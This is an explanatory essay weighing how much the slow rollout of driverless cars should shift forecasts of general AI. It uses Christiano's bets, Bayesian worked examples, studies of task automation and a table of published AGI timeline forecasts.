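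## How far should the driving record move a forecast of general AI?

The slow arrival of driverless cars is fairly weak evidence that general AI will also arrive slowly, because driverless cars would probably have taken a long time even if general AI does not. On plausible numbers, it takes a few percentage points off the chance that general AI arrives by a given date. Brooks drew a much stronger conclusion from it.

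### Driving as a lower bound

In his 2019 post, Brooks argued that a machine with human-level general intelligence could drive a car, so general AI cannot arrive before self-driving cars do. Urmson expected driverless cars to take 30 to 50 years, which would put general AI in 2049 at the earliest. Brooks expected general AI far later because he considers driving a very low bound. In a survey of 18 people for a book by Martin Ford, he had answered 2200, and the average answer was 2099. He later wished he had said 2300.

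If general AI includes driving, it can't arrive before machines can drive as well as people, but Brooks's date for that is less certain. He took Urmson to mean cars that can drive anywhere without human help, while Urmson's fuller remarks were about how long such cars would take to spread. Machines could match human drivers decades before they replace most of them, so the date by which self-driving cars become widespread doesn't limit how soon general AI could arrive.

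Brooks also treated the date for driving as fixed. His argument shows that general AI can't come before machines can drive, but both could still come soon. If AI took over much of AI research, it could also write better driving software, and a forecast based on the pace of human engineers would then put both dates too late.

AI abilities can also develop in an unexpected order. For example, a mathematician using Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Driving may be harder for a machine than it seems to us because evolution made people very good at seeing and reacting quickly. An AI that surpasses people at research before it drives well would not be general AI in Brooks's sense, but it could still transform science.

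Running a legal, insured taxi service is also a stricter test than being able to drive. Waymo has to satisfy regulators, insurers and the public, whereas a teenager can get a licence after a short test. California banned the cars from freeways despite their low crash rate on ordinary streets. In other ways the service is an easier test, because Waymo chooses the streets and its remote staff can help. The crash rate alone is weak evidence of ability, because a car can avoid crashes by not driving.

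### Paul Christiano's bets

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets after that, and in April 2016 he put the chance at 60%. He lost because only Phoenix clearly qualified when the bets came due. A reader pointed to about eight cities where Cruise was operating or had announced a service, but some of these services had waiting lists or ran only at night, and Cruise stopped driverless operation everywhere three months later.

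Christiano then estimated that reaching ten of the 50 largest cities would take about another two and a half years, until early 2026. Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025 and had opened in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026. If those services meet his terms, the original seven-year forecast was about three years too early.

He decided that he should have said 30% to 40% in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The lost bets are weak evidence about his judgement, because they all depended on nearly the same event and he had given himself a 40% chance of losing.

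The experience made him only slightly more cautious about AI. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 there would be AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He had two reasons for not going lower. First, he had spent 10 to 20 hours studying driverless cars, compared with thousands on AI. Second, people in the driverless-car field tended to think that even a 30% chance of driverless cars in ten cities by 2023 was too high, while the AI researchers he most respected thought his 30% for AI by 2033 was too low.

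Christiano had overruled the driving experts and was wrong, so learning to trust specialists would, if anything, have moved his AI forecast earlier. But people who expect general AI soon are more likely to become AI specialists, and he chose which specialists to trust. His account is also evidence against the common view that experts were wildly optimistic about driving. The failed predictions that Brooks collected came from executives, who had a commercial incentive to be optimistic.

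### Why wasn't driving solved first?

In December 2023, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about using evidence to do good, asked how general AI could arrive by 2030 or 2035 when no car could yet drive wherever and whenever a person can. Driving seems like a narrow task, so AI should master it long before everything else.

One reply was that 12 years is a long time in AI. In December 2011 few researchers worked on neural networks, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that revived interest in them, did not yet exist. Another reply was that people familiar with generative AI already knew it was unreliable, so the lack of self-driving cars added little to what they knew.

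A forecaster who considered general AI very unlikely by 2043 cited the delay in self-driving cars as evidence that AI may learn some tasks slowly because real-world feedback is expensive. A critic objected that the forecaster also blamed immature algorithms and weak computers. Either of those could explain the delay, the critic argued, so it was poor evidence that expensive feedback was also an obstacle.

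The forecaster also described how possible developments would affect the forecast. If driverless taxis still struggled with crowded car parks in 2030, the forecaster would consider general AI less likely. If cars quickly learned to drive in new countries, the forecaster would consider it much more likely. The forecast would stay the same if taxis had spread across the United States but remained rare elsewhere.

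In late 2025 a sceptic on the forum argued that deployment of driverless cars was roughly where it had been five years earlier. Waymo's fleet had grown from about 600 cars in 2020 to 2,000 in August 2025, which was 0.0007% of the 280 million vehicles registered in the United States. Those numbers measure scale but not reliability, and over the same period the cars had become reliable enough to carry the public in several cities.

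By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, so driverless taxis are now in regular use. But the original question was about a car that can drive anywhere, which still doesn't exist. Waymo is also far from replacing human drivers. If its fleet doubled every year and a half, as its rides recently did, the fleet would take about 15 years to grow from 2,500 cars to 1% of American vehicles.

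### A worked example

The forum question amounts to asking how surprising slow progress in driving would be if general AI were near. Bayes' theorem shows how much the answer should matter. Let L be the view that a long tail limits general AI as it limited driving, and suppose someone starts out 50% confident in L. They think slow driving had a probability of 0.9 if L is true and 0.6 if it is false. Their confidence then rises to

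(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

They have also seen fast progress in other areas of AI, which they think had a probability of 0.3 if L is true and 0.8 if it is false. Their confidence falls to

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 36%

These inputs are illustrative, and the table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| Change to the inputs | Confidence in L after slow driving | After fast progress as well |
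|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 36% |
| Start at 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Start at 80% | 86% | 69% |
| Slow driving has probability 0.8 if L is false | 53% | 30% |
| Slow driving has probability 0.3 if L is false | 75% | 53% |
| Fast progress has probability 0.6 if L is true | 60% | 53% |
| Fast progress has probability 0.1 if L is true | 60% | 16% |

The initial probability of L matters most, followed by how surprising fast progress in driving would be if L were true. Slow progress in driving is only weak evidence for L if it was likely even with L false. For example, if slow progress had a 60% probability with L false, observing it could raise the probability of L from 50% to at most 62.5%, even if L made slow progress certain.

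The 0.6 figure is probably too low, because small test fleets, dangerous mistakes and weak onboard computers would have slowed progress in driving regardless of what limits general AI. The comparison with lidar also suggests that slow growth in experience caused much of the delay. If the figure is 0.8, slow progress in driving raises confidence in L by only three percentage points.

To turn this into a forecast, suppose general AI has a 15% chance of arriving by 2035 if L is true and a 60% chance if L is false. The overall chance starts at 37.5%. Slow progress in autonomous driving lowers it to 33%, and fast progress elsewhere then raises it to 44%.

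The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether L is true. Counting Waymo's and Tesla's slow progress as separate evidence would give 69% confidence in L instead of 60%, but this would be a mistake because many of the same obstacles slowed both companies.

### Choosing the slowest case or the fastest

People cite driving because it was slow, which makes it weaker evidence than a case chosen at random. Suppose ten uses of AI each have a 60% chance of progressing slowly if L is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If one chosen at random turns out to be slow, confidence in L rises from 50% to 75%. But someone who searches all ten for a slow one will almost certainly find one if L is true, and will still find one 89% of the time if L is false, so finding one raises confidence only from 50% to 53%.

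Benchmarks have the opposite bias, because researchers tend to build them for abilities that are about to improve. Fast progress on benchmarks is therefore less surprising even if L is true. In the table, raising the probability of such progress under L from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the final confidence in L from 36% to 53%.

A broad sample of ordinary work avoids some of this bias. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US Department of Labor list and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

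The failure rate therefore fell by about a quarter in 15 months, or 21% a year, compared with 24% a year for Waymo's disengagements per mile. On these tasks, AI was gaining reliability no faster than driverless cars had, and much more slowly than METR's time horizons suggest. This is some of the best evidence for the driving analogy, although the data don't include 2026 models. Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, but only at minimally sufficient quality.

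Forecasting records are selective too. Predictions about driving were famously too early, but recent predictions about AI have mostly been too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (famous open questions in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis) was about 2054.

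Experts also underestimated AI progress in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Todd puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025.

AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months that Todd examined. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Their record was much better than that of car executives, though Todd mostly scored predictions about benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

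### Partial and full automation

Another argument for late general AI is that full automation has to wait for the skill AI masters last. If a job needs ten skills, and AI has an independent 90% chance of mastering each by a certain date, it has only a 35% chance of mastering all ten, though on average it will have mastered nine. AI could therefore automate most of a job while full automation is still unlikely.

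If general AI has to do all human work, including physical work, driving could be the slowest skill for it to learn. Driving has little bearing on when AI can do most office work, although another skill, such as judging which research is worth doing, could delay that.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how much the slowest part matters. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

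1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI instantly did half of all research work, research would go twice as fast, and at 90% it would go ten times as fast, because people would only have to do the remaining tenth. Full automation would remove the limit set by human work, but partial automation could still bring general AI much closer.

AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected a similar sequence, in which AI first speeds up research but has to wait for human oversight, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle. Academic science seems to be at an early stage. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT, and that scientists followed up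 on its output after about a third of their requests.

Experts disagree about how far partial automation can speed up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether six years of AI progress could soon fit into two, a threefold acceleration. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters, people with strong records on general forecasting questions, gave it 8%. Threefold is also the top of METR's range for Anthropic in November 2026, although METR compared progress with a different period.

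The skill AI is slowest to learn may not stay slow, because companies have more reason to work on it once AI can do everything else. They can also reorganise a job around it, as Waymo did by having remote staff assist its cars. Mertens and colleagues found that AI improved broadly across text-based tasks instead of jumping ahead in a few, so any one of these tasks is less likely to lag far behind the others. Their study doesn't cover physical work, for which the driving record is more relevant.

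### Current forecasts

Forecasts of general AI differ by decades, partly because they describe different things.

| Who | When | What AI has to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | November 2026 | Replace a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind co-founder | – | The cognitive tasks that most people typically do ("minimal AGI") | 50% by 2028 |
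| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind chief executive | October 2026 | Everything the human mind can do | Two to three years |
| Panel of AI experts | April to May 2026 | Outperform strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Every task, better or more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| The same researchers | 2023 | Every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

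The AI Futures Project's forecast is about partial automation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define its target as the point where a company would rather do its research with AIs alone than with the best human team working without AI. They moved their forecast earlier after METR's assessment of Anthropic, and they assume nobody deliberately slows development. By contrast, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

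Legg gave his estimate in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, which The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including the ability to develop new scientific theories.

Hassabis's forecast date for AGI moved closer during 2026. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he was still saying three to five years in June. Musk, by contrast, kept pushing back his dates for driverless cars, though a forecast that moves closer can still be wrong. Hassabis also proposes an "Einstein test", which is meant to assess whether an AI has reached AGI, as Kanchwala explains in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). The test is about scientific discovery,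 so an AI could pass it without being able to drive.

The most recent forecast from a broad group is the expert panel's in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The event forecast is AI outperforming the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Combining the panel's median answers gives roughly a 20% chance of this by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

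The panel's definition leaves out some of the long tail because it excludes driving and allows AI to fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. The survey closed before the Riemann proof and METR's assessment of Anthropic. The panel expected the best 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but a model passed three hours while the survey was still open.

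The wording of the question made a large difference in the 2023 survey. The researchers' median date for AI that can do every occupation was 69 years later than for AI that can do every task, even though an AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by noting that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. Driving is more relevant to the forecast for full automation than to the others, because that forecast covers physical work and Waymo's cars became reliable years before they became common.

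All of these forecasters made their predictions after developers had missed their deadlines for driverless cars, and most probably took that into account. Anyone who pushes the predicted dates back because driverless cars were slow to arrive may therefore be counting the same evidence twice. An adjustment makes more sense for a forecast that only extends a benchmark trend, since the trend contains no information about driving.
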